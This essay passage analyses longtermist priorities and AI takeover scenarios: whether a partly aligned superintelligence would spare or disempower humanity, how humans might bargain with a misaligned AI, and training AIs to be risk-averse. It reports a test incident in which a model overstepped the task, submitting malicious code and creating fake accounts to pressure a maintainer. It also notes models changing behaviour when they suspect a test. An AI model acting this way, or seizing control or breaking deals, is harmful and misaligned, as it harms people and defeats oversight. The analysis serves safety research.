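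The estimate of F matters just as much. On a bounded view, a surviving civilisation might easily achieve 90% of the best feasible value. With S at 80%, ending the risk would then add 0.18 and perfecting the future only 0.08. In Forethought's estimates, the flourishing problem ranges from about twice the size of the survival problem (when S is 65% and F is 50%) to 9,801 times its size (when S is 99% and F is 1%). A range that wide supports taking flourishing seriously, but it isn't enough to decide how to divide effort between the two. That also depends on how much progress each unit of effort would produce, which MacAskill considers the weakest point in the case for flourishing.

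Preventing catastrophes may also be worth less than the product suggests, because worlds that need saving may be badly run in other ways. In one illustration, the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1% and a 38% risk. F then averages 10% and the risk averages 20%. But if someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance that they are in the badly run world. The future they save is therefore worth 1.9% on average, about a fifth of the 10% estimate.

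The correlation could also run the other way. Perhaps very capable AI needs much less computation than people expect. That would speed up the transition and make a takeover more likely, but it would also let a civilisation create more value from the same resources. Worlds at greater risk of takeover could then also have more to gain. Forethought finds the first effect more convincing but says this is debatable.

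"Survival" is a slightly misleading name for S, since some existential catastrophes leave humans alive. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, MacAskill estimates a less than 1% chance that something happens by 2100 to stop Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars. He expects the human species to continue in most cases where AI disempowers humanity, and AI to settle space in nearly all of them. If he is right, reducing existential risk from AI mostly affects who controls the endowment and what they do with it.

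### Whether futures fall into two groups

Maxipok would still be a good guide if futures came in only two kinds, a claim MacAskill and Assadi call Dichotomy. Under Dichotomy, almost all the probability lies in two clusters of futures, one with value near zero and one at some high value, and no action can move the future outside them. Bostrom himself wrote that existential risk is a less useful concept if plausible futures vary continuously in how good they are.

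The less someone can reduce the risk, the narrower the upper cluster has to be. If a government can cut the risk by ten percentage points, differences of 1% between good futures hardly matter to its decision. But a researcher might hope to cut the risk by only one part in a million. That researcher can safely follow Maxipok only if nothing else they could do would improve the surviving future by more than about one part in a million.

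One defence of Dichotomy draws on Bostrom's suggestion that many civilisations that are good enough would approach the optimal path over time. If any civilisation able to achieve 1% of the possible value would go on to achieve 90%, few futures would fall in between.

A single immortal dictator could take society in many directions. Such a ruler might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid learning it for fear of changing their mind. Freer societies could also commit their resources to some purpose before thinking it through.

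A better argument for convergence comes from how very rich people might spend. Suppose someone's satisfaction is f(x) + g(y), where x is the number of stars they spend on themselves and y is the number they spend on moral goods. Each additional star they spend on themselves adds less than the one before, while each star of moral spending adds the same amount. For example, let f(x) be the natural logarithm of x and g(y) be y/1,000,000. This person would spend a million stars on themselves, because beyond that point another star would add less than the millionth it would add if spent on moral goods. If they owned a trillion stars, they would spend the other 99.9999% on moral goods, despite caring very little about them.

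This is a good reason to expect that most of the endowment will go to whatever people want without limit, but it doesn't show that they will want the right things. Some people might want to collect galaxies for their own sake, or to live as long as physically possible. Many might want to be the richest person alive. Each would stop caring about more wealth once they were ahead, but the competition between them would have no end. People with sincere moral aims could still be wrong about morality and fill galaxies with temples to their god. We would therefore need a further argument that people's unlimited desires will be good before concluding that they will converge on what is best.

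Another possible defence is that value has a low ceiling, which nearly every surviving civilisation might get close to. But the ceiling would have to be low enough for most futures to reach and high enough that the universe isn't already near it. And unless badness also has a limit, futures could still range from slightly bad to terrible, with no reason to form a single cluster near zero.

The best uses of resources might also be the only ones that count. MacAskill and Assadi use "valorium" to mean whatever produces the most value per unit of resources. If other likely uses produce less than a thousandth as much, a civilisation that makes anything else would achieve almost nothing compared with the excellent future of one that makes valorium.

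An argument for this conclusion has to compare the best uses of matter with the uses that future people are likely to choose. It isn't enough that almost all possible arrangements of matter are worthless, because nobody would choose those arrangements. Almost no possible arrangement is a working car either, yet car factories reliably make cars.

Human experience gives mixed evidence about the size of that difference. A few people have described moments of joy for which they would have given up years of life. But perceived brightness and loudness grow roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and there is some evidence that pleasant feelings do too. MacAskill and Assadi also offer a choice between ten years as good as the best experiences of one's life and three days of the best possible experience, followed by a neutral state for the rest of the ten years. Ten years is about 1,200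 times as long as three days, so if value adds up over time, anyone who prefers the ten years must think the best possible experience is less than about 1,200 times as good as the best they have had.

That preference may only reflect a lack of imagination. Evolution had reason to make human pain more intense than human joy, because an animal can die in minutes, and nothing that happens in so short a time can benefit it as much as death harms it. Other minds might be able to feel joy as intense as the worst human pain. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic about how much better the best uses of resources are than the rest, which seems right given how little evidence there is.

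### Dividing the resources

Even if only the best uses of the endowment count, different groups may control different parts of it. If the groups that make valorium hold 30% of the endowment and everyone else's use is worth practically nothing, the future's value is about 0.3, or about 0.6 if those groups hold 60%. Individuals might also split their own resources between valorium and other things, so the future's value need not fall into one of two clusters.

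Small changes in how the endowment is divided can matter more than small changes in risk. If survival is likely, moving one more percentage point of the endowment to the groups that make valorium adds about 0.01. Cutting the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point adds only 0.003, because the future has a value of only 0.3 if catastrophe is avoided. Yet the shift in the endowment does not count under maxipok, because it does not drastically change humanity's potential.

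This reply also works against convergence, as long as some groups don't converge. It is weaker against a bounded view, on which even a small share in good hands could bring value close to its maximum. Much would then depend on whether the other groups use their shares to do harm.

If the future is divided among a very large number of groups, its possible values could again fall into roughly two clusters. Suppose 10,000 groups hold equal shares, and each independently has a 10% chance of making valorium. The total would almost certainly be between 9% and 11% of the best feasible value, so the future would have a value of about 0.1 if humanity survived and zero if it didn't. But if better moral reasoning raised each group's chance to 12.5%, the upper cluster would move to about 0.125. Under Dichotomy, no action could have that effect, yet improving moral reasoning this much would be worth as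 much as ending a 20% risk of catastrophe.

MacAskill and Assadi add that nobody can be confident in any of the arguments for Dichotomy. If someone gives half their credence to a view with two clusters and half to a view where value varies smoothly, a good part of their probability lies in the middle. They might still act as if Dichotomy were true if they thought far more was at stake if it was. They could reach this conclusion by assuming that some ordinary good, such as avoiding a stubbed toe, has the same value on every moral view. More is then at stake on a view where the best uses are a thousand times as good as typical ones than on a view where they are ten times as good. But even more is at stake on a view where they are ten billion times as good. Unless credence falls as fast as the stakes rise, ever more extreme views dominate, much as ever larger payoffs do in the St Petersburg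 gamble.

Another defence of maxipok, which doesn't need Dichotomy, is that perhaps the effects of wars, dictatorships and changes in values all fade with time, and only a catastrophe has permanent effects. If so, the sensible aim would be for civilisation to survive in any form, including an AI civilisation. Alignment work would no longer be a priority, which few supporters of maxipok would accept. MacAskill and Assadi also think some values or institutions are at least as likely to become locked in this century as humanity is to go extinct.

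### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

On the Effective Altruism Forum, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt objected that maxipok is a heuristic, so it makes no sense to call it false. He argued that a heuristic is good if it gives better answers than the rules people might otherwise have followed, even if it is occasionally wrong. Bostrom's paper supports this reading, since he called maxipok "at best" a rule of thumb and meant it as an aid to setting priorities. Cotton-Barratt added that before giving up the rule, he would want practical guidance on how to find better actions, not just proof that they exist.

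This is a good answer to the world-government case, which is a single example with convenient numbers. Maxipok also has a practical advantage, because rival states can more easily agree not to end the world than agree on which values should shape it. The same answer works less well against the survival and flourishing figures. If surviving futures achieve only 10% of what is possible, following maxipok means ignoring most of the available value in ordinary decisions as well as strange ones. Maxipok could still be the best rule as long as nobody has a reliable way to improve those futures, but research could find one.

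Cotton-Barratt also finds the strict version of Dichotomy implausible and suggests a weaker one. In the weaker version, most of the things civilisation could lock in that lead away from the best outcomes would leave it with less than 10% of the value it could otherwise have had, and so would be existential catastrophes themselves. He accepts exceptions, such as an even split of the universe between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that doesn't.

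The weaker version protects maxipok by broadening the term "existential catastrophe" considerably. Preventing a bad constitution or a poor division of space would often count as reducing existential risk, so maxipok would recommend much of what MacAskill and Assadi want people to do. Greaves notes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that there is no complete agreement on what the term covers. The choice of threshold makes a large practical difference. Forethought's model counts a future as a failure to survive only if its value is within 0.1% of zero. On the logarithmic view in the previous section, an ideal civilisation around one star achieves 1.4% of the best feasible value, which is acceptable by Forethought's threshold but a catastrophe if the threshold is 10%.

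Under maxipok, the choice between the cautious and ambitious options described at the start depends on whether common-sense utopia counts as acceptable. If it does, the cautious option has a 95% chance of an acceptable outcome and the ambitious option has a 70% chance. On a linear view, common-sense utopia loses almost all of humanity's potential, so the cautious option's chance drops to 5% while the ambitious option stays at 70%. Someone who wants to use maxipok to defend a guaranteed minimum must therefore first decide how much that minimum is worth.

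## What a partly aligned AI might leave to humanity

If AI systems far more capable than humans take control, humanity will have only what those systems leave it, so any guaranteed minimum will depend on them. Some people expect humanity to be left enough for a good life even if alignment mostly fails. They argue that keeping humanity alive would use almost none of the systems' resources, so a system that cared about humans only slightly would still do it.

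### What sparing humanity would cost

Only about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light fall on Earth. Suppose a superintelligence, an AI system far beyond human ability in nearly every field, built a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors around the Sun. It could leave a gap for Earth and lose less than a billionth of the energy. Keeping people alive would take even less. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky puts the power use of a human body at 100 watts, or 800 gigawatts for everyone alive. That is about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

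The system might have a use for the Sun's matter as well as its light. The Sun contains most of the mass within four light years, and *On Eating the Sun* cites a physical limit on computing speed that rises with a computer's mass. But leaving the Sun entirely alone would mean giving up only one star in 10^22.

An AI would lose far more resources through delay. The fastest way to industrialise would probably make Earth uninhabitable, so an AI that kept people alive would have to go more slowly. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, guesses that the delay would be closer to a month than a year. The reachable universe shrinks by about one part in five billion each year, so a month's delay would lose about one part in 60 billion, or more than a hundred billion stars. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, an essay by MIRI's Nate Soares, Christiano estimated that killing humans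 would gain an AI between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion of its resources, which is consistent with this figure.

These figures assume a patient system. If a system valued everything 10% less for each year it had to wait, a month's delay would reduce the value of everything it wanted by nearly 1%, and a slight concern for humans wouldn't be enough to make it accept the delay. The system might shorten the delay by building first on the Moon, Mercury and the asteroids, where low gravity makes it easier to launch material.

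### The case for a little kindness

Christiano defines "kindness" narrowly, as the fraction of an agent's resources that it would spend on helping existing weaker agents get what they want. He thinks that with a kindness of one part in a billion, an AI system wouldn't need to kill anyone. At one part in a trillion, it might store people's minds and run them later instead of keeping their bodies alive.

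Humans, the only intelligent species we can observe, are much kinder than this. A trillionth of humanity's yearly resources is about $100, and Christiano points out that people would spend far more than that on preserving the environment, or even on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He thinks humanity would give more than a millionth of its resources to protecting what weaker creatures want, which is over a million times as much as a trillionth.

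AI systems might be very different from humans, but Christiano sees no good reason to be confident that they will be a million times less kind. Humans have some kindness toward other species, though evolution did not select for it. Preferences seem to form messily in any mind, and the messier they are, the better the chance that a trillionth of them are kind. Training also pushes AI systems toward kindness in ways that evolution did not push humans, since they learn to imitate human writing and developers reward them for treating people well. Humans are only one example, which is weak evidence about minds in general but probably better than a guess about which preferences are rare. Acting on a preference this weak also takes so few resources that competition would hardly select against it.

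Christiano still puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%. He describes three ways this could happen, and thinks each is more likely than an AI killing people for their resources because it doesn't care about them at all. Rival AI systems might fight each other, in which case a few days' head start could decide who gets most of the universe. A fairly weak system might kill people because it had no other reliable way to win. Or a system might want something else that conflicts with human survival, such as turning Earth into a data centre. Another commenter on Soares's essay at first gave a 50% chance that a misaligned AI takeover would kill more than 99% of people, then later lowered this to about 20%, with a 40% chance that it would kill more than half.

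Sparing humanity is therefore a small sacrifice mainly for a system that has already won. During the takeover, sparing people could make a system lose, and a kindness of one part in a trillion wouldn't be enough for it to accept that risk.

### Living well on a small share

Vladimir Nesov argues in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* that survivors could live very well. When humans let a species die out, it is usually because preserving it would mean giving something up. When they treat animals badly, as in factory farming, the suffering is a side effect of getting something useful from them. Neither reason would apply to a technologically mature superintelligence, because it would need very few of its resources to keep humans alive and would have no use for them. To treat humans well, it would need only about as much concern for them as people would probably have for a civilisation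 of intelligent octopuses. Few of us would let the octopuses die if saving them were safe and took almost no resources.

Once such a system had decided to give humanity some resources, it would have no reason to run humanity's home badly, since good technology and government would use only part of those resources. But humanity's matter and energy would still be limited, so no human could ever grow into a mind as powerful as the ruling AI systems. After the stars burned out, a civilisation with little stored energy would also have to shrink or end sooner than one with a lot.

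Nesov defends the future of humanity, by which he means everything that develops out of present civilisation, whether or not it includes anyone alive today. He accepts that a stingy AI might let everyone die and later rebuild humanity from genetic data and internet archives. This would provide a minimum for the species but not for the people living now.

In a comment below the post, Nesov roughly estimates a chance of perhaps 2% that humanity gets a significant part of the endowment, a 20% chance of extinction, and a 1% chance of futures that warp humanity into something people would reject on reflection. This leaves about 77% for permanent disempowerment in good conditions.

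How much these probabilities matter depends on how value grows with resources. The table below assumes that "a significant part" means a tenth of the endowment, that disempowered humanity gets one star, and that people would use either ideally. On the bounded view, a single star provides 80% of the achievable value.

| Outcome | Probability | Contribution to expected value, linear view | Contribution to expected value, bounded view |
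|---|---|---|---|
| A significant share | 2% | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| Permanent disempowerment | 77% | Less than 10^-22 | 0.62 |
| Extinction | 20% | 0 | 0 |

On the linear view, nearly all the positive value comes from the 2% chance that humanity gets a significant share. Even if disempowered survivors were given the whole Milky Way, that 2% would still contribute about fifty million times as much as the 77% chance of disempowerment. Moving one percentage point of probability from extinction to disempowerment would add almost nothing, while raising the 2% to 3% would increase expected value by half. On the bounded view, about 97% of the value comes from the disempowered futures, and moving a point from extinction to disempowerment would add four times as much value as moving one from disempowerment to a significant share.

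The linear result also assumes that AI systems produce nothing of value with the rest of the endowment. If their use of it were even 1% as good as the ideal, the 77% would contribute 0.0077, almost four times as much as the 2%. Someone with a linear view therefore needs to know both how many galaxies the AI systems would leave to humans and what they would do with the rest.

### Why a low price may not be enough

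Yudkowsky compares asking an AI to leave a gap in its Dyson sphere for Earth's sunlight to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77. That is the same fraction of Arnault's $170 billion as Earth's sunlight is of the Sun's output. Arnault could easily afford it, but a stranger who asked would probably get nothing because Arnault has no particular reason to pay.

The comparison is aimed at people who say that the solar system is so big that even an AI that didn't care about humans would leave Earth alone. It works against them, but it doesn't refute Christiano. He expects an AI to have slight concern for humans, and he points to how few resources humans would need only to argue that slight concern would be enough. Yudkowsky himself notes that if someone could make an AI care about people, 800 gigawatts would keep them alive, and the size of the solar system would hardly matter.

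Soares adds that an indifferent system would have positive reasons to destroy life on Earth. By his rough recollection, burning a square metre of the biosphere releases about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. This might speed up the system's expansion a little and let it reach a few more galaxies. Destroying life might also prevent humans from building a second superintelligence to compete with it. These gains are small, but they would be enough for a system that doesn't care about life at all. The energy equals only about ten days of sunlight, and a commenter replied that even several AI guards for every human would take few resources compared with feeding the humans.

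The two sides mostly agree about what an AI with no concern for humans would do, but disagree about how likely an AI is to have some concern. Soares thinks that making an AI care even slightly is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem, because the concern would have to last as the system became more capable and reconsidered its goals. He refers to the orthogonality thesis, the idea that a mind of any intelligence can have almost any goal. AI training also differs from evolution. Humans became kind while they were not very intelligent, and evolution has had little time to change them since, but developers keep training AI systems as they get smarter. Christiano replies that further training would remove kindness only if kindness made a system do worse in training.

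The kind of concern an AI would have is a harder problem. Soares considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something like humans, but most ways of caring about a creature may not give it what it would want on reflection. An AI might grant people's wishes exactly as stated, so that only the most careful people survived. It might prefer to build an improved version of humanity, much as people who wanted to preserve nature might redesign it so that wild animals no longer suffered. And if the AI could get more of what it valued by using humanity's resources for a slightly different creature, the fact that humans need few resources wouldn't protect them.

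Christiano thinks this exaggerates the difficulty. If you tried to help some weaker creatures and they told you they hated your plan, you would try something else. You wouldn't need a complete theory of their interests to see that they didn't want you to kill them. Soares answers that people's preferences aren't very consistent, so they might agree to each of a long series of changes and end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. The discussion did lead him to think it somewhat more likely that a misaligned AI would warp existing humans instead of killing them.

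Christiano's reply gives a decent reason to expect that a kind AI wouldn't kill people who asked it not to, but much less reason to expect that their descendants would have good lives after millions of years in its care. Nesov's 1% for warped futures therefore looks low. On the bounded view, a higher figure would matter a great deal, because the added probability would be taken mostly from the futures that hold nearly all the value.

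People's treatment of animals isn't entirely reassuring either. They may spend more than a millionth of their resources on animal welfare, but they spend far more on eating animals. Nesov answers that a superintelligence wouldn't need anything from humans. But it could still want something from them for its own sake. A taste for power over others could make up a trillionth of its preferences just as kindness could. Christiano accepts that an AI might have preferences about humans that conflict with what humans want, though he thinks training gives it much less reason to develop spite than evolution gave humans.

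### A ruler with something to gain

Humans might be safe even from a purely self-interested AI if it gained more by leaving them alone. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) applies an old argument about dictators to AI. A bandit passing through takes everything, but one who rules a territory for years takes only part of what people produce, because people who lose everything stop producing.

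In Thompson's model, the AI gives no weight to human welfare, and nobody can punish it or escape from it. In each period it can tax people and get T, or it can take everything. Taking everything yields a larger amount S the first time but only s in each later period, because people then have little reason to work. If the AI values income in the next period at a fraction δ of the same income now, it will prefer to tax when

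δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

If taking everything yields 100 in the first period and 10 in each later period, while taxing yields 60 every period, the AI will tax as long as its discount factor δ is at least 0.44. Thompson expects an AI to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. He also considers a world with several rival AI systems, where even the greedy ones have a reason to take less because people can move to a less greedy one.

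The argument depends on humans producing more for the AI than it could get from the same resources without them. Suppose machines could yield 70 in every period from the land and energy that people use. That is more than the 60 the AI gets from taxes, so it would replace people with machines however patient it was. Thompson replies that even if the AI were better at everything, humans would keep a comparative advantage in simpler work, and the AI would leave that work to them because its own time would be more valuable elsewhere.

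Yudkowsky anticipated this reply. Comparative advantage shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is more productive at everything, but not that the stronger one gains more from trade than it would from taking the weaker one's land. Horses could still do some useful work after cars arrived, but often not enough to pay for their hay. Comparative advantage would keep humans safe only if they made better use of Earth's sunlight than a superintelligence could, by the superintelligence's own standards, which seems very unlikely once its technology is mature.

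Thompson's argument is more convincing for the early years, when AI systems might still depend on human factories and workers. Even then, the tax would leave people only what they needed to stay productive. Thompson notes that the same reasoning applies to slavery, where a patient owner would provide food and healthcare because healthy slaves produce more. Nesov's case for good lives assumes instead that humans would be useless to the AI, so the two arguments can't both apply at the same time. The AI would have a reason to exploit people while they were useful, and would lose its self-interested reason to keep them when they stopped being useful.

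### What tests of current models measure

We can at least test on today's AI systems whether training on human writing makes a system respect people who stand in the way of a task. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In July, the British government's AI Security Institute found that models had acted against real people during its cybersecurity tests (AISI, 2026). In one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, and it was running without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic uses in its general-release models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model's actions went beyond the test and affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the most serious case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created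 fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. AISI reported no real-world harm.

To find out why this happened, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The investigators found similar results in models from other companies. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the underlying problems as motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

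After these incidents, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment will cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low". It kept the estimate at "low" in its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. These ratings cover harm from its current models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models' tendencies might change suddenly as they get larger.

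Researchers also don't know how well behaviour in tests predicts behaviour elsewhere. In Anthropic's audits, 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2 transcripts and 32% of Claude Opus 5 transcripts showed signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic gives little indication of how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. AISI calls tests for misalignment "still nascent" and considers them much harder than tests of ability, because testers have to find out what a model will do when it has an opportunity to misbehave.

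The incident weakens the hope that a system that understands human welfare well will act on it, since a model can correctly say that an action would hurt people and then take it anyway. But these tests show almost nothing about how a superintelligence would divide the universe, because none of them put a model in secure control of vast resources to see what it would leave for others. They also couldn't detect the amount of kindness that Christiano has in mind. A system with a kindness of one part in a trillion would behave just like one with none whenever helping someone took more than a trillionth of what it had, which is true of nearly every choice in a test.

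### From slight concern to a share

Partial alignment makes a guaranteed minimum plausible but not dependable. The AI's concern would have to be for people as they are, exist before the takeover turned violent, and last. It might not last if AI systems that spend nothing on humans outgrow those that do, until no concern for humans is left. A system could avoid this by delaying its spending on humans until the competition ended, but humanity would have to survive until then. If each of the three conditions had an independent 80% chance, the chance of all three would be about 51%. The real probabilities are unknown, and the conditions are probably not independent, but an estimate near 50% doesn't require much pessimism about any one condition.

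A commenter on Nesov's post objected that permanent disempowerment would require the AI's concern for humans to fall within a narrow range. If it cared slightly less, humanity would die out, and if it cared slightly more, it would share power. Whether this is right depends on how the AI's view of how well humans are doing changes as they get more. Suppose the AI maximises wH + (1 − w)A, where w is the weight it gives to human interests, H is how well it thinks humans are doing, and A is how far it has achieved its other aims. Let s be the fraction of the endowment it leaves to humans.

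If H and A are the logarithms of the two shares, the best choice is s = w, so an AI that gives humans a tenth of the weight leaves them a tenth of the endowment. If H and A simply equal the two shares, each star adds the same amount to whichever side gets it, and the AI keeps everything unless w is at least a half. A third possibility is that a few stars might nearly satisfy the AI's concern for humans, while its other aims have no such limit. In that case, we can model H with the bounded curve 1 − 0.2^n, where n is the number of stars humans get, and set A equal to the AI's own share.

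| Weight on human interests | Both logarithmic | Concern nearly satisfied by a few stars | Both linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trillionth | Ten billion stars | About 15 stars | Nothing |
| One tenth | 10^21 stars | About 30 stars | Nothing |

In the middle case, humanity stays disempowered even if the AI cares a hundred billion times as much, because that extra concern only about doubles the number of stars it leaves to humanity. The octopus analogy suggests concern of this kind. Most people who wanted to save the octopuses would be content once the animals were safe and comfortable, and probably wouldn't feel obliged to give them a tenth of the universe.

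Humanity's share of the endowment need not be proportional to how well aligned the AI is. If an AI's concern for humans is easily satisfied, making it care more would help secure a minimum but would barely increase humanity's share. An AI would leave humanity a large share only if it kept seeing value in giving humans more long after they were comfortable, or if humans had negotiated a share while they still had something to offer.

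## Bargains between humans and partly aligned AI systems

The terms humans could negotiate depend on what each side would get without a deal, which negotiators call its fallback position. If a house seller already has an offer of $300,000, they won't accept less from another buyer. If that buyer can get an equally good house for $320,000, they won't pay more. The two can agree on any price in between. But if the seller's other offer were $330,000, no price would suit them both.

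Some people expect a misaligned AI to settle with humanity because fighting would destroy things that both sides want. There should then be some way of dividing those things that both prefer to a fight. Even an AI that was sure to win could avoid some damage by making a deal.

But a deal can be better than war for both sides and still leave humans with a very small share. An AI that is sure to win would give humans no more than it would lose by removing them. If human resistance would delay its expansion into space by a month, the AI would lose more than a hundred billion stars, by the previous section's figures. Humans could then demand up to that many, which would be a huge minimum but a negligible share of the stars the AI could reach.

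Sparing humans could slow the AI down too. If fighting would delay it by a week and sparing humans would delay it by a month, it would do better to fight, and humans would have nothing to bargain with. Humans also need resources early on, when the AI has the fewest to spare. Farming takes up about a third of the world's land, and people would still need food now even if the AI promised them a distant galaxy later.

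Rational opponents sometimes go to war even when a settlement would suit them both. They may misjudge each other's strength, want something they can't divide, or have no way to make each other keep an agreement. The last problem is probably the most serious between humans and a partly aligned AI. The AI could accept a settlement, use it to gain strength, and break it once it had nothing to fear. So humans have the most bargaining power while the AI could still lose a conflict.

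### The smallest offer an AI would accept

Suppose an AI has a 30% chance of taking the whole endowment and gets nothing if it tries and fails. If its utility (how much it values an outcome) is linear in resources, it values the attempt as much as a guaranteed 30% of the endowment and would refuse any smaller offer.

Now suppose that extra resources quickly matter less to the AI. Let its utility from a share x be x/(x + k), where k is one millionth of the endowment. A millionth of the endowment then has a utility of 0.5, and the whole endowment almost exactly 1. The attempt has an expected utility of 0.3, so a guaranteed share is equally good when x/(x + k) = 0.3. This makes x equal to 0.3k/0.7, or about 4 parts in 10 million. That is still more than 8,000 galaxies, but humans would keep 99.99996% of the endowment.

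Both figures are for an AI that is certain humans will keep their promise. If it thinks the probability of this is q, the promised share must have a utility of 0.3/q, so the linear AI needs a share of 0.3/q and the easily satisfied AI needs 0.3k/(q − 0.3).

| Chance of payment, in the AI's view | Linear AI needs | Easily satisfied AI needs |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% | 4 parts in 10 million |
| 50% | 60% | 1.5 parts in a million |
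| 31% | 97% | 3 parts in 100,000 |
| Below 30% | No offer is enough | No offer is enough |

Neither AI would make a deal if it thought it was less likely to receive the promised share than to succeed in a takeover. If it thought receiving the share was more likely, humans could make up for the easily satisfied AI's doubts with a slightly larger offer, but the linear AI's doubts would soon require more than humans could offer. Partial alignment wouldn't necessarily help. A linear AI that also gave slight weight to the share humans hold would still want 30%, because its utility would still rise linearly with its own share. Its concern for humans would lead it to accept less only if it expected a fight to harm people in ways beyond reducing their share.

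Humans also have a fallback. In this example, they have a 70% chance of keeping everything without a deal, so if their values are linear, they can offer the AI at most 30%. If the AI trusts them completely, the only possible deal is 30%, and neither side gains from it. If the AI thinks they are only 50% likely to keep their promise, it needs to be promised 60%, and humans who intend to keep that promise would be much worse off than if they refused. Any distrust rules out a deal, unless the deal brings some other gain.

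One such gain is avoiding the damage of a conflict. Suppose a fight would destroy a tenth of the endowment whoever won. The AI's fallback would be worth 27% of the endowment and the humans' fallback 63%, so humans could offer the AI up to 37%. A deal would be possible if the AI thought payment at least 73% likely. If it thought payment only 50% likely, the fight would have to destroy about 23% of the endowment for a deal to be possible. Delay alone would destroy far less than that, so a deal would require a substantial chance that the war would wipe out both sides.

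Humans and an early AI might have more to gain by working together against a later one. An early AI might have little chance of taking over, and its developers may soon replace it with a more capable system that has different goals. Suppose the early AI has a 1% chance of ending up with everything, a later AI has a 49% chance, and humans have a 50% chance. If the early AI's help would raise the humans' chance to 75%, they could promise it any share under a third of what they kept and still expect to keep more than they would without its help. Even if the early AI thought humans were only 50% likely to keep the promise, a share of about 2.7% would be enough to match its original 1% chance. Both sides can gain even if they value resources linearly, because the deal lowers the later AI's chances.

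Humans might also value resources less linearly than this. Take the earlier bounded curve, 1 − 0.2^n for n stars, and assume that losing the fight means extinction. A 70% chance of the whole endowment is then worth the same as a guaranteed three quarters of a star. People with this view could give the distrustful linear AI its 60%, or even almost everything, and still be better off than if they fought. So people who mainly want a minimum could accept deals that people who want a large share would have to refuse. But they would need to trust the AI, because if they thought it only 60% likely to leave them anything, its promise would be worth at most 0.6, compared with 0.7 for refusing.

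### Training AIs to be satisfied with less

Developers may be able to influence how an AI values resources. Thornley and MacAskill (2026), in *Risk-Averse AIs*, propose that AI companies train their systems to be risk-averse in resources, so that each extra dollar or unit of computing power adds less utility than the one before. Such an AI would choose a certain $40 over a 50% chance of $100. The companies would still try to give it good goals, with risk aversion as a backup in case they failed. If the AI ended up caring only about making paperclips, it might still prefer a reliable wage that bought a few paperclips to a rebellion that could fail.

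Thornley and MacAskill recommend the utility function u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw), where w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future pay. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, because the AI makes the same choices between gambles however rich it is. A higher α makes the AI more risk-averse. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) calculate that with α at 0.01, the AI values a 50% chance of $100 as much as about $38 for certain. The $38 is called its certainty equivalent for the gamble.

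If the AI thinks a rebellion would succeed with probability p and humans would pay with probability q, and a successful rebellion would make it enormously rich, it will cooperate for anything above

(1/α) × ln(q/(q − p))

With p at 30%, the AI needs about $36 to cooperate if it is sure of payment and $92 if it thinks payment is 50% likely. Thornley and MacAskill use a harder case, in which rebellion has a 50% chance of success and the AI thinks payment is only 51% likely. The AI would need about $394, while a linear AI would need 98% of the universe. If the AI discounts future income by 10% a year, $394 is worth the same to it as about 10 cents a day, which is roughly 0.1% of what AI companies charge for the same amount of work from their best models. An AI with α at 0.000001 would be close to neutral about gambles of $1,000 but would still cooperate for $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day,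 which is far less than a day's work from a superintelligence would be worth.

They suggest paying every running copy of the AI, since one copy might not care whether another gets paid. They also suggest paying far more than the minimum, both because developers may have misjudged how risk-averse the AI is or how much it trusts them, and because AIs may have interests that matter morally.

An AI can be too risk-averse to cooperate, however. Suppose it could steal $10 with a 99% chance of success, or cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. With a risk-aversion coefficient (α) of 0.01 it would cooperate, but with an α of 0.1 it would steal, because $10 would give it most of the utility it could get from any amount of money.

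Humans could also pay an AI for useful work. Suppose that solving some safety problem would lower the AI's chance of a successful takeover from 50% to 49%. An AI that values resources linearly would want almost 2% of the universe to do it, but the risk-averse AI would want $1.99. It might be most useful to pay to learn the AI's true goals. A company could give the AI some money to spend on anything safe and see what it chose. Paying in points that the company controlled would be cheaper than paying real money, but an AI that cared about points might also care about something else, such as paperclips, and could rebel to get it.

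### Objections to risk-averse AI

An AI with α at 0.01 and a guaranteed $800 has a utility of 0.9997 out of a possible 1, so it would rebel only if it thought a takeover was more than 99.97% likely to succeed. A mature superintelligence might well be that confident. Thornley and MacAskill accept this and aim their proposal at earlier systems, which could help align the later ones.

If small payments can buy an AI's cooperation, other people or other AIs might try to buy it too. Risk aversion gives some protection against this. An AI that thinks its developer is 51% likely to pay $394 would turn down an outsider's offer of the whole universe if it thought that offer was at most 50% likely to be real. The developer has to be more trustworthy than the outsider, and it has the advantage that it can build a record of paying.

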